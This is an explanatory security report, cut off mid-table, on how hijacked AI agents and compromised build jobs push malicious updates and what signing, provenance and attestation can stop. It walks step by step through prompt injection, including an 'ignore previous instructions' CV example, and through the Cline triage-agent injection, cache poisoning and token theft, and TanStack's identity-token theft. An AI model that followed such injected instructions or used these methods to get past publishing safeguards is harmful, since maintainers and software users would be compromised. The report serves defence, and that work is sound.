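# Hijacked AI agents and malicious updates: what signing and remote attestation can stop

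## Agents, updates, signatures and attestation: the background

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out by running commands, calling online services or sending messages to other programs. Companies now give agents rights that used to belong to administrators and release engineers, such as publishing new versions of software, changing the settings on employees' laptops and rewriting the instructions that other agents follow. An attacker who gains control of such an agent can use those rights to push a malicious update through the genuine channel with genuine credentials. Two cryptographic checks might stop the update. A digital signature shows which key approved a piece of data, and remote attestation shows which software a distant machine loaded. Whether either check works depends on how much the attacker took over and what the check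 covers.

### The agent process and its credentials

The agent process is the running program that calls the language model. The model may run on another company's servers and only returns text, which the agent process turns into commands and carries out using tools and credentials. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, divides the work into five layers. Perception takes in messages, documents and tool results, and planning uses the language model to select the next step. Memory holds past conversations and stored files, action calls the tools, and coordination hands tasks to other agents. The agent process runs on the host, which consists of the machine, its operating system, its firmware (the low-level code that starts the hardware) and, in a data centre, the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several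 virtual ones.

An agent's behaviour depends as much on its configuration as on its code. The configuration consists of the model the agent calls, the tools it may use, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the process places ahead of every task. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, includes this configuration in its definition of an agent. The configuration usually changes more often than the platform beneath it. It can also change while the program file stays the same, so a check on the program file alone would miss the change.

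The process needs credentials to act on other systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists the likely ones. OAuth access tokens grant a program limited rights to a service. OpenID Connect adds identity tokens, short-lived credentials that a program such as an automated job can use to prove which workflow it belongs to. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs. Some products instead run the agent under a person's account. Microsoft's agent for drafting device policies, for example, runs under an administrator's account and cannot exceed that account's permissions. The NIST draft leaves open how to keep permissions narrow when nobody can fully predict at deployment what the agent will need to do.

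### Hijacking by text and hijacking by break-in

Hijacking means making an agent process act for an attacker. The easiest method is prompt injection: the attacker plants text in the material that a language model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. Without logging in to anything, a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Security people call this indirect prompt injection, and agents are badly exposed to it because so much of their work is reading text written by strangers.

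Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases, SQL injection, by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets data as a command. A language model has no such separation; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the weakness. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the agent can call.

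*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that better models can only partly protect agents from these attacks. An agent may receive a message claiming that the security team needs an urgent release, and observe exactly the same thing whether the claim is true or false. Any policy must then act with the same probability, p, in both cases. The agent wrongly acts in a share p of the false cases and wrongly refuses in a share 1 − p of the true ones, so lowering one error rate raises the other. The argument covers only claims that the agent cannot check when it has to act. Cryptographic proof of who sent the message, a question to the user or a look at outside records can help the agent tell the two cases apart, and none of these depends on a better model.

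Taking over the agent's process or its host is a different attack from prompt injection. The attacker runs code inside the process, alters its memory or copies its credentials, perhaps through a malicious library or a flaw in the operating system, and doesn't need to persuade the model of anything. In prompt injection, the program runs exactly as its developers wrote it, and the attack, as Forough and colleagues put it, touches no authentication boundary. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call the result a hijacked authorized agent. The agent still holds valid credentials, so it passes both the login check and the permission check.

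### Software releases, company policy and agent instructions

An update is any change that one party pushes to other systems. The most familiar kind is a software release. An agent that maintains a code library might merge a fix, build version 2.4.1 and publish it to a public registry. Other companies' systems would then download it automatically. Booth and colleagues list agents that develop and deploy software among the uses NIST may study.

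A corporate policy change alters the rules for a company's devices or accounts. In Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, an administrator can upload a document of requirements, and an agent drafts device settings from it, according to Microsoft. Hidden text in the document could distort the draft but would take effect only if the administrator missed it, so the approval step is important. A related agent manages the rules for who may sign in and under what conditions. It creates new rules in report-only mode and, Microsoft states, changes existing ones only after an administrator explicitly approves.

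Agents' own instructions are the newest target. Suppose a supervising agent rewrites a customer-service agent's system prompt to let it grant refunds of up to 200 euros without approval. No program file changes, but the customer-service agent behaves differently from the next conversation on. Both this change and the Intune change are policy updates, because they alter rules that machines then enforce.

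### Five degrees of control

Which checks are still reliable depends on what the attacker controls. The table lists what an attacker might control, from the agent's inputs down to the attestation key, the hardware-protected private key that signs attestation reports.

| Degree | What the attacker controls | Example | What an attestation report is still worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's inputs | Hidden instructions in a document, e-mail or bug report | Correct, but it contains no trace of the hijacking |
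| 2 | The agent process: its code, memory or credentials | A malicious library running inside the process | Reveals altered code if the alteration came before measurement; misses later changes in memory |
| 3 | The operating system | An intruder with full administrator rights on the machine | Worthless if the operating system itself produces the report; if separate hardware does, still accurate about what the machine loaded at start-up |
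| 4 | The hypervisor and firmware | A dishonest cloud operator | Still useful for a confidential virtual machine, as long as the chip's own protections hold |
| 5 | The attestation key | A key extracted from a chip or leaked from a factory | Nothing: the attacker can sign any measurement |

A higher degree usually includes the lower ones. Whoever controls an ordinary operating system can read the memory of every process on it, including any tokens stored there. Confidential virtual machines are designed to be an exception. Each one runs entirely inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the host. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's version, lists what a hostile hypervisor can do to such a machine: pause it, restart it from a snapshot, feed it false device input or switch it off. The hypervisor cannot read the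 machine's memory, and it cannot change that memory without detection. An attacker at degree 4 may therefore be unable to reach an agent process that an attacker at degree 1 can hijack with a paragraph of text.

A higher degree also does not necessarily mean more damage. If an agent already has the right to publish software, an attacker may need only degree 1 to cause a malicious release. Forough and colleagues instead sort attackers into outsiders, neighbours on the same machine, malicious infrastructure operators and compromised agents. Their outsider has degree 1 and their operator has degree 4. They consider hardware protection a direct defence only against the operator. A compromised agent has degree 2 on its own machine and degree 1 over its peers, through the messages it sends them.

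### What a valid signature proves

A signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key sk secret and publishes the public key pk. For a message x, the signer computes

σ = Sign(sk, x),

and anyone can then run Verify(pk, x, σ). The test succeeds if σ came from sk and x has not changed by a single bit, and nobody without sk can feasibly produce a σ that passes. So a valid signature on an update proves that this key signed these bytes.

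A signature does not prove why a release was signed. If a hijacked agent has access to a signing key, the signature on its malicious release is valid, although nobody at the company wanted that release. Signing also does not involve checking the content, so an update containing a back door can have a valid signature. Provenance, a signed record of which build system produced a package and from which source, adds facts about origin, but creating it does not involve inspecting the code either.

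Permission also has to be checked separately, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) measured what happens when it isn't. The paper simulated a federation of eight organisations whose agents send each other requests. It tested 14 attacks, adding one layer of checks at a time, with up to 75 trials per attack spread over five language models. In one attack, a recognised certificate authority used a genuine signature to vouch for an agent belonging to an organisation that the authority did not own. A rule limiting each authority to its own organisation stopped the attack in every trial; without it, the attack was stopped in 75% of trials, only because the language model happened to refuse. In another attack, someone replaced the model behind an agent. The agent's key and certificate stayed the same, so the identity and certificate checks stopped none of these attempts.

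Old messages are also a risk, because a signature stays valid when somebody resends the same bytes. In the same experiment, the identity and certificate checks made no real difference to such replay attacks, with 15% stopped without them and 17% with them. Adding a rule against processing the same transaction twice raised the share to 75%. An update system similarly needs a way to recognise last year's vulnerable version, whose signature still verifies.

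### Remote attestation, step by step

A signature identifies a key but doesn't show what software is using it. As Mihalcea observes, a compromised server can still present a valid certificate. Remote attestation is meant to fill that gap with a signed report of what a machine loaded. It relies on a hash function H, such as SHA-384, which turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value. Changing one bit of the data changes the value, and it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same value.

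1. **Measurement.** The machine starts with a fixed value m, say all zeros. Before each component runs, the component already running hashes it and folds the result into the running measurement: m′ = H(m || H(component)), where || means joining two strings end to end.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier, the party that will check the report, sends a fresh random number n, the nonce.
3. **Signing.** The hardware signs m and n together with the attestation key.
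4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature, checks that n is the number it just sent, and compares m with a list of approved values.

The formula in the first step makes the history hard to rewrite. Each value depends on the one before, so the same components in a different order give a different result. If honest firmware measures a malicious kernel before it starts, the kernel can still add values to the chain, but it would have to find a collision in H to reach the approved result. This works only if the machine protects the earlier values from the kernel with tamper-proof storage or a signature.

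AMD's processors use a slightly more complex formula. Asad and colleagues describe how a separate security processor on the chip builds the measurement one page of memory at a time as a virtual machine starts. For each page, it hashes the previous measurement together with the hash of the page's contents, its address, its type and its access permissions. In a typical launch, the result covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the first small file system, the kernel's start-up options and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover disks mounted later, downloaded code or later changes in memory, so an agent installed on an ordinary disk would not appear in the measurement. To include the agent, the builder has to extend the chain, for instance by having the kernel measure a hash that covers the whole disk image.

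To check the report, the verifier obtains the chip's certificate and follows it up to AMD's root key. It should hold its own copy of that key, since a network attacker could substitute a false one. A valid signature shows only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report, so the verifier must also confirm that debugging is off, the firmware is recent enough, the nonce is right and the measurement is one it expects. The deployer computes the expected measurement in advance, which requires builds that are identical byte for byte, since even a different timestamp in one file would change the result.

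An attacker could also connect to the verifier from one machine but pass along a genuine report from another, healthy machine. To prevent this, the healthy machine can put a hash of its connection key into the signed data, which ties the report to one connection. Mihalcea treats this binding as essential to every use the draft describes, including a service that releases passwords and keys only to a machine that has passed attestation. Such a service would help against one form of degree 2, because it would refuse a thief working from an unapproved machine, even if the thief had a stolen token.

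### Who decides: the roles in RFC 9334

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334) gives standard names to the parties in remote attestation. When an agent asks an update service to accept a release, the agent's machine is the Attester, and its signed report is Evidence. The chip's manufacturer is the Endorser, which vouches that such chips measure and sign properly. Whoever publishes the approved measurements, often the software's maker, is the Reference Value Provider. The Verifier judges the Evidence and issues an Attestation Result, which the update service, as the Relying Party, uses to decide whether to accept the release. The Verifier Owner and the Relying Party Owner are the administrators who write the rules that the Verifier and the Relying Party, respectively, apply.

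One machine may play several of these roles. Outside the IETF, people often use "verifier" for both the party that judges the evidence and the party that acts on it. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, uses the word this way. The group insists that the verifier must grant or withhold something based on the report. Attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only files reports in a log that nobody reads.

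Attestation reports can take two routes. In the background-check model, as RFC 9334 calls it, the Relying Party forwards the Evidence to the Verifier and waits for a verdict. In the passport model, the Attester gets the verdict beforehand and can show it to several services. This saves time, but the verdict may predate a recent problem, so Mihalcea recommends the background check where freshness matters most. The extra wait seems acceptable for software releases, which are rare and consequential.

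Birkholz and colleagues require the Verifier to obtain its policy securely. A list of approved measurements is a set of rules that machines enforce, so changing it is a policy update. A hijacked agent with the right to edit the list could approve its own malicious build. Approval also has to rest on some examination of the software, because a hash only identifies it. The Trusted Computing Group suggests independent audits and public logs of deployed programs for this purpose, and warns that one bad software push can make an entire fleet unsafe even if its hardware is trustworthy.

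### A correct report from a hijacked agent

Suppose an agent maintains a company's software library. At 09:00 its machine starts and measures, in order, the firmware, the kernel, the agent's code and its system prompt, producing a value, m₄, that is on the update service's approved list. At 09:05 the agent opens a document from a supplier. The document contains hidden instructions to add a line to the library that sends users' passwords to an outside address, and then to publish a new version. The model follows them. At 09:10 the update service requests attestation before accepting the release. It sends a fresh nonce, the hardware signs m₄ with the nonce, and every check passes.

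That report is accurate. The machine loaded the approved firmware, kernel, code and prompt, and all four are still in place. But the agent was hijacked through the model's input, which the procedure did not hash.

One problem is that measurements can be out of date. A nonce proves that the hardware signed after 09:10, but Birkholz and colleagues caution that the signed values may be much older, and here they date from 09:00. Even a new measurement can become outdated a moment later. Mihalcea concludes that frequent re-attestation can shorten this gap between check and use but cannot eliminate it. If the attacker had replaced the system prompt file at 09:05, a new measurement at 09:10 would have exposed the change. Code injected into the agent's running memory is harder to catch, because hashing the files again would not find it.

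Measuring more often, however, does not help against the poisoned document, because the machine would get m₄ every time. Hashing every document the agent reads would leave a record for investigators, but the verifier would have nothing to compare the hashes against, since the agent's job is to read documents that nobody has approved beforehand.

The figures from Nguyen and Husain show the same split. They added a check of the agent's model, tools and system prompt against approved versions. The share of attacks stopped rose from 0% to 100% for swapped models and from 27% to 100% for altered system prompts, but stayed at 52% for prompt injection. The models themselves stopped those injections, and their results varied widely: two of the five never stopped the injection, while another stopped it in 93% of trials. All five were several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the 52% is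 a poor guide to current agents. But the check would make no difference to prompt injection with a stronger model either, because injection doesn't change the model, tools or system prompt that the check compares.

Their perfect scores came from a simulation that compared values inside a single program and used no attestation hardware. In the software package that Nguyen and Husain released, the agent's own host writes the report, and they acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify it. The check therefore catches someone who tampers with the configuration on an uncompromised machine, but an attacker at degree 3 could get past it.

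Mihalcea proposes requesting fresh evidence of the agent's enabled capabilities, policy settings and current permissions just before any high-impact action. This would expose an injection that got the agent to enable a new tool. But the agent in the example used only tools and rights it already had, so its evidence would look the same as usual.

Rules that restricted the action itself did better in the simulation. One rule blocked any attempt by an agent to change records at another organisation's request, however it was worded. This raised the share of such attacks stopped from 16% to 71%. The rest got through because the rule applied only when the agent called one particular database-writing tool.

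## The Cline release of February 2026: from an issue-triage agent to an unauthorised update

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run inside an editor or from the command line. Users install the command-line version from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February 2026 an intruder published version 2.3.0 of that package, using a genuine publishing token that Cline believed it had revoked. The intruder probably got the token through a second agent, which Cline had set up to answer bug reports.

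### The triage agent

On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added an automated job to their code repository on GitHub. Whenever anyone opened an issue, which is a public bug report or request, the job started Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as an agent to read it and write a first response. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the job's settings made this dangerous. Anybody with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, the issue's title went straight into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

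Cline had limited the job in other ways. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the job could read the repository and write to issues but not change the code. The only secret it could access directly was a key for Anthropic's service. Judging by those permissions alone, a hijacked triage agent could do little more than post bad replies and run up a bill.

In a copy of the repository, Khan tested issue titles that posed as an error message and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The agent complied in every attempt. An npm package can contain scripts that run automatically during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect the code first. The package's address also looked like Cline's own. *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by Snyk, a security company that works with Cline, explains that GitHub makes a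 change saved in anybody's copy of a repository reachable through the original's address. An attacker could go from degree 1, control of the agent's inputs, to degree 2, running code inside the agent's job.

### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

The triage job had no publishing tokens, but the nightly release job did. It ran at about 2 a.m. UTC and published a test version of Cline. The two jobs shared a cache, which GitHub provides so that jobs needn't download the same files every time. Any job on a repository's main branch can read and write this cache, even if the job was never set up to use caching.

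A job cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. However, GitHub had changed its clean-up rule in November 2025. It now deleted the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache passed 10 GB, where previously it had done so only every 24 hours. Khan described how an attacker could use this:

1. The attacker's code in the triage job fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, and GitHub deletes the genuine entries.
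2. The code stores altered files under the names that the nightly job will look for.
3. The nightly job restores these files, which replace one of its clean-up steps with the attacker's code.
4. That code copies the job's publishing tokens for npm and for the two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension.

The nightly job looked up its cache entries by name, and each name included a hash of the file that lists the project's dependencies. That file is public, so an attacker could compute the same name. The hash also covered only the list, not the files restored from the cache.

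The tokens for publishing nightly versions could also publish production releases. The two extension stores tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and on npm Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Cline later told Khan that it required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but this approval was part of Cline's own release process, which someone with the npm token could bypass by uploading a version directly.

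### Disclosure, and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by e-mail. He tried three more times, got no substantive answer and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the two extension stores. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token.

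The exposed npm token still worked because Cline's staff had deleted the wrong one, Rizwan explains. The npm page they used to check the deletion did not list the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens. Under Cline's revised procedure, staff test whether the old credential still works.

### What version 2.3.0 did

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. Cline's security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) in the OSV vulnerability database, describes a single addition, a step that ran during installation and put OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. The Cline program itself was byte-identical to the one in version 2.2.3. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after its release.

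*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the release. That number fits the package's normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the incident, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Fewer than 4,000 people may have received the release, because automated builds and repeated installations also count as downloads.

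The advisory rates the severity as low. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, agrees because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the installation did not start its Gateway, the background service through which it accepts commands. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. Likhith was more alarmed and described OpenClaw as a lasting foothold with access to files, passwords and the command line. That description fits a machine running the Gateway, which version 2.3.0 did not start.

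The low rating describes only the harm this payload did. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) points out that the same installation step could have delivered a program that steals passwords. No check at Cline or npm limited the intruder to a harmless payload.

### Who took the token, and how

The intruder used a genuine npm token that Cline had tried and failed to revoke on 9 February. The triage job had been open to injection for seven weeks. But nobody has published direct evidence of how the token left Cline's systems. SafeDep describes the method of theft as publicly unconfirmed, and Rizwan presents the route through the cache only as a possibility.

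The circumstantial evidence for that route is strong. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way, with a clean-up step stopping without any output. Khan recognised this as a typical trace of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had written and made public.

Michael Bargury, another security researcher, then used an AI tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity. He recovered a deleted issue from 28 January with an injection in its title (Bargury, 2026, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*). The account that opened it was called "glthub-actions", with a lower-case L in place of the first i. The issue's title closely resembled those Khan had tried in his copy of the repository, which he confirmed had been public. The attacker therefore probably learned the method from Khan's tests, twelve days before Khan published it.

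Bargury is highly confident that this account both stole the token and published the release. The evidence is stronger for the theft than for the release. The issue shows an attempted injection, and the failed jobs suggest that somebody reached the cache a few days later. But almost three weeks passed between the issue and version 2.3.0, enough time for someone else to have obtained the token. The account's owner is unknown, though Khan has denied owning it. Bargury suspects a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the payload was harmless and the same account had just probed a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* still lists the actor as unknown.

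### Attesting the agent and signing the package

Remote attestation of the triage agent's code would not have stopped the release. As with the supplier's poisoned document earlier, the hostile text arrived as input, so every report would still have matched the approved values. A report that covered the agent's tools would have correctly listed a shell, because Cline had given the agent one.

The triage agent also did not publish version 2.3.0, since Cline had removed the agent eight days earlier. Whoever published it used a stolen token, which npm accepted without checking what software was running on the computer that sent it. Attestation of that computer could have let npm refuse the token if it came from an unapproved one.

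Signing the package was not enough either, because version 2.3.0 had a valid signature. In the registry data that Plate reproduces, 2.3.0 and a genuine nightly version from the same day are signed with the same npm key. The key belongs to npm, which signs whatever an authorised account uploads, and the unwanted installation step was already in the package when npm signed it.

A second signature, made with the Cline maintainers' own key, could have blocked the release, but only if users' installers had refused any version without it. The maintainers would also have had to keep the private key out of the nightly job's reach, for instance on a hardware device. If they had stored it beside the npm token, the thief could have taken both.

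### Binding publication to a named workflow

A long-lived publishing token works for anyone who holds it, on any computer, until somebody revokes it. In July 2025, GitHub, which operates npm, made trusted publishing generally available, which uses short-lived identity tokens instead (GitHub, 2025). The package's owner first registers a repository and a workflow, the file that defines an automated job. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that names both. npm accepts the upload only if these names match the registered ones. The owner then has no permanent publishing token that a thief could copy and use weeks later.

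Trusted publishing would have stopped version 2.3.0 only if Cline had also switched off the old tokens. According to npm's documentation, a package with trusted publishing still accepts ordinary tokens until its owner disallows them in a separate setting. Plate infers from the registry data that Cline had turned on trusted publishing but still allowed publishing with tokens.

It is unclear how far Cline had moved to trusted publishing by then. Likhith writes that every earlier legitimate release used it. Yet Khan found an npm token among the nightly job's secrets, and Rizwan lists using only trusted publishing among the changes Cline made in response to the incident. Plate's example of a properly published version doesn't show how Cline published before the unauthorised release, because the timestamp in its version number, 12:17 UTC on 17 February, is 51 minutes after that release.

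npm's own rules gave some maintainers a reason to keep a token. At the time, each package could have only one registered workflow. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the September announcement that lifted this limit, acknowledges that maintainers had resorted to workarounds or kept long-lived tokens for their other workflows. The public accounts do not explain whether this was Cline's reason. A package can now have up to ten such connections, according to npm.

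Binding publication to a workflow does not protect against an attacker who is already running code inside that workflow and can steal its identity token or alter the package. The poisoned cache could have given an attacker that access during a nightly run, but by 17 February Cline had removed the cache from its release jobs. A strict binding would therefore have blocked the actual release, though perhaps not an earlier one from inside the nightly job.

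With staged publishing, a newer npm feature, a job uploads a version, and users can install it only after a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub recommends that owners let their workflows stage versions instead of publishing them directly. A maintainer still has to notice that something is wrong, but a nightly job submitting a version 2.3.0 would be fairly conspicuous. Long-lived tokens that skip the two-factor check can still publish directly. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) sets January 2027 as the target for ending this.

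### Missing provenance as a warning sign

npm automatically attaches provenance when a public package is published from a public repository through trusted publishing. Version 2.3.0 had none, and the registry listed its publisher as an ordinary user account instead of GitHub's automated service. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. Likhith gives the missing provenance, the change of publisher and the new installation step as reasons. The release stayed up for eight hours, although these warning signs were public almost at once.

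pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has a "no-downgrade" setting, described in its security guide, *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. With this setting, pnpm refuses any version with weaker evidence of origin than earlier releases, such as one that lacks the provenance they had. This would have blocked Cline 2.3.0 for anyone using the setting, provided that earlier Cline versions had provenance. But users have to turn it on, and Plate was still asking npm and other package managers for this kind of support after the incident.

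The rule also produces false alarms. *Trust policy downgrades*, the documentation of another installer, aube, explains that some maintainers publish by different methods from one version to the next, and that some companies' mirrors of the registry omit the provenance data. pnpm soon needed a way to make exceptions, which Kochan's *pnpm 10.22* illustrates with particular versions of chokidar and webpack, two widely used packages. Every exception removes the protection for the versions it covers. The rule also cannot catch a malicious release published through the genuine workflow, because that release has the usual provenance.

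Waiting to install new versions would also have kept out the unauthorised update. By default, pnpm now ignores any version less than a day old, and Cline 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes for a day, unless the user makes an exception.

npm has also restricted the mechanism that the intruder used. Since July 2026, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced, npm version 12 no longer runs the installation scripts of dependencies unless the user allows them. The announcement does not spell out whether this covers a program that a user installs directly by name, as Cline's instructions recommend. An intruder could in any case put the harmful code in the program itself, where it would run as soon as the user started Cline.

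### Removing the agent's path to the release job

Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its task requires. Khan advised Cline to limit the triage agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. He also advised Cline to stop using the cache in release jobs, and to publish nightly versions as a separate package with a token valid only for that package.

If the thief did come in through the triage agent, any one of these changes, made before the theft, would have prevented the release. Without a shell, the agent could not have installed the attacker's package. Removing the cache from the release jobs would have confined the attacker's code to the triage job, and a separate nightly package would have kept the stolen token from publishing anything under Cline's main name. On 9 February Cline removed the triage job and took the cache out of its release jobs,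 but the thief probably already had the token. To prevent the release after the theft, Cline had to revoke the token or have npm refuse tokens altogether.

Projects can also restrict who can start the agent. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in build systems, tested a workflow in which Cline's own agent responded to any comment that mentioned it. An issue disguised as a routine diagnostic request got the agent to publicly post a list of the owner's private repositories. The study recommends letting only the repository's owner and members call the agent. Strangers could then no longer start it themselves, but a member might still ask it to look at a stranger's issue, and the hidden instructions would reach the model.

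Cline removed its triage agents. Rizwan promises that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. An agent with read-only access can still leak information, since the agent in the *GitInject* test only had to read a list and repeat it in a reply. But without a shell, a hijacked triage agent could not have run the code that filled and poisoned the cache.

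## Malicious TanStack packages with valid provenance, May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. *Shai-Hulud compromises the @tanstack ecosystem* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that one of them, react-router, has more than 12 million downloads a week. The project already used trusted publishing, which could have stopped the unauthorised Cline release. All its maintainers had two-factor authentication, and every release came with signed provenance. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker nevertheless published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, all with valid provenance. The attacker's code ran inside TanStack's genuine release job and used that job's identity rather than a stolen npm token.

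### From a pull request to the release job's cache

A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can open one from a fork, which is their own copy of the code. TanStack ran an automated job on pull requests to measure how they affected the size of its packages, which required building the contributor's code. GitHub normally requires a maintainer's approval before running such jobs for a first-time contributor. This job used a trigger called pull_request_target, which skips the approval and runs the job in the context of the original repository.

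A comment in the workflow file, reproduced in SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*, shows that whoever wrote the job had seen the danger. It describes one job that runs the untrusted code with read-only permissions and a separate, trusted job that posts the result. This separation kept strangers from changing the repository, but it did not protect the shared cache, which was also the weak point at Cline. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, written by its maintainer Tanner Linsley, GitHub saves the cache with an internal credential that a job's permission settings don't affect, so the "read-only" job could still write to the cache.

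The attack took about a day (all times are UTC):

1. On 10 May at 17:16, the attacker forked TanStack's router repository and renamed the copy "configuration", which made it harder to find in a search for forks.
2. On 11 May at 10:49, they opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build". At 11:11 they added a file of about 30,000 lines, which the size-measuring job ran during its build.
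3. At 11:29, the job saved a 1.1 GB cache entry with the attacker's files in it, under the name that the release job would look for.
4. At 11:31, the attacker reset the pull request to match TanStack's current code, so that it showed no changes, and closed it.
5. At 19:15, a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix. That started the release job, which restored the poisoned cache.

SafeDep counts at least eight pushes over about 12 hours, starting shortly after midnight, so the attacker had several chances to refine the method. As in the Cline case, the attacker could work out the cache entry's name from a public file. According to heise's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack has since admitted that it was careless about a trigger that GitHub had warned about for years.

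### Taking the identity token from memory

TanStack's release job had permission to request the identity tokens that trusted publishing relies on. After the job restored the cache, its build and test steps ran the attacker's programs. These programs found the GitHub process that runs the job, copied the identity token from its memory and used the token to upload packages directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed.

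None of this required new techniques. The memory-reading script was copied word for word from a March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a component that many GitHub workflows use, and still contained a comment crediting its source. The attacker may not have needed the script, because Kennedy found that the malware also reads two environment variables that let a workflow request a fresh token from GitHub. TanStack concludes that "any code path in the workflow can mint a publish-capable token".

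Two early accounts of how the packages were published differ from TanStack's. SafeDep wrote that the attacker used a stolen GitHub access token. Kennedy wrote that a commit in a fork started its own workflow run, and that TanStack's trusted publishing settings were too broad to block it. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) supports TanStack's version. It records that the packages were published through the trusted publisher, and it lists the same two workflow runs as the post-mortem, both of which began with ordinary merges. Kennedy's advice to restrict trusted publishing to one workflow on one protected branch is sensible, but it would not have stopped these uploads, which came from the right workflow on the right branch.

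The attacker's code was running in both release jobs that evening, although nobody had altered the file that defines the publishing workflow. TanStack's statement that the workflow "was not compromised" is true only of that file.

The packages contained a program that ran during installation and searched the machine for passwords and keys, including those for cloud services, GitHub and npm. It then looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. Kennedy reports that if the malware was running in a build job with permission to request identity tokens, it could publish through that job and submit valid provenance for the new package. The malware spread to more than 170 packages. Its victims included Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) states that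 the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

### An automated job, not an AI agent

The attacker hijacked an automated job that followed a fixed script and did not call a language model. The malicious commit listed "claude" as its author, but TanStack says the attacker fabricated this identity and that it was not Anthropic's Claude. SafeDep thought the name could be either misdirection or a sign of AI-assisted tools. Anyone can enter any author name in a commit, so the name is weak evidence for either.

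An AI agent in the same job would have had the same access. When GitHub allows a job to request identity tokens, every step in the job can request them. If TanStack had added a step in which an agent with a shell read the latest changes and wrote the release notes, the agent could have read the two environment variables and requested a publishing token in a single command. An attacker would then not have needed the poisoned cache or the memory-reading script. A hidden instruction in a pull request description might have been enough, if the model followed it.

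In that case, the attacker would have gone from degree 1 to degree 2. They could also have reached degree 2 without manipulating the model, since the agent's own libraries might have come from the poisoned cache.

Attackers can also get in through an agent. In a request for comments on a new cache design, GitHub includes agent-driven workflows among those that may handle untrusted input and can write to the shared cache. Cline's triage agent ran in such a workflow.

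### What the provenance recorded

npm's provenance relies on Sigstore, a signing service that saves projects from having to keep a long-term signing key. A job creates a temporary key pair and sends its identity token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate, which ties the new public key to the job's repository and workflow. The job signs the provenance with the matching private key. Anyone who holds the identity token can go through the same steps and get a genuine certificate.

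The attacker did so, according to an analysis by the project behind SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for provenance. The resulting records were indistinguishable from those of legitimate TanStack packages, and every field in them was true.

| Field | Value for the malicious packages | What the value does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | A build machine hosted by GitHub | Which programs ran on that machine |
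| Repository | TanStack/router | Files that the job got from elsewhere, such as the cache |
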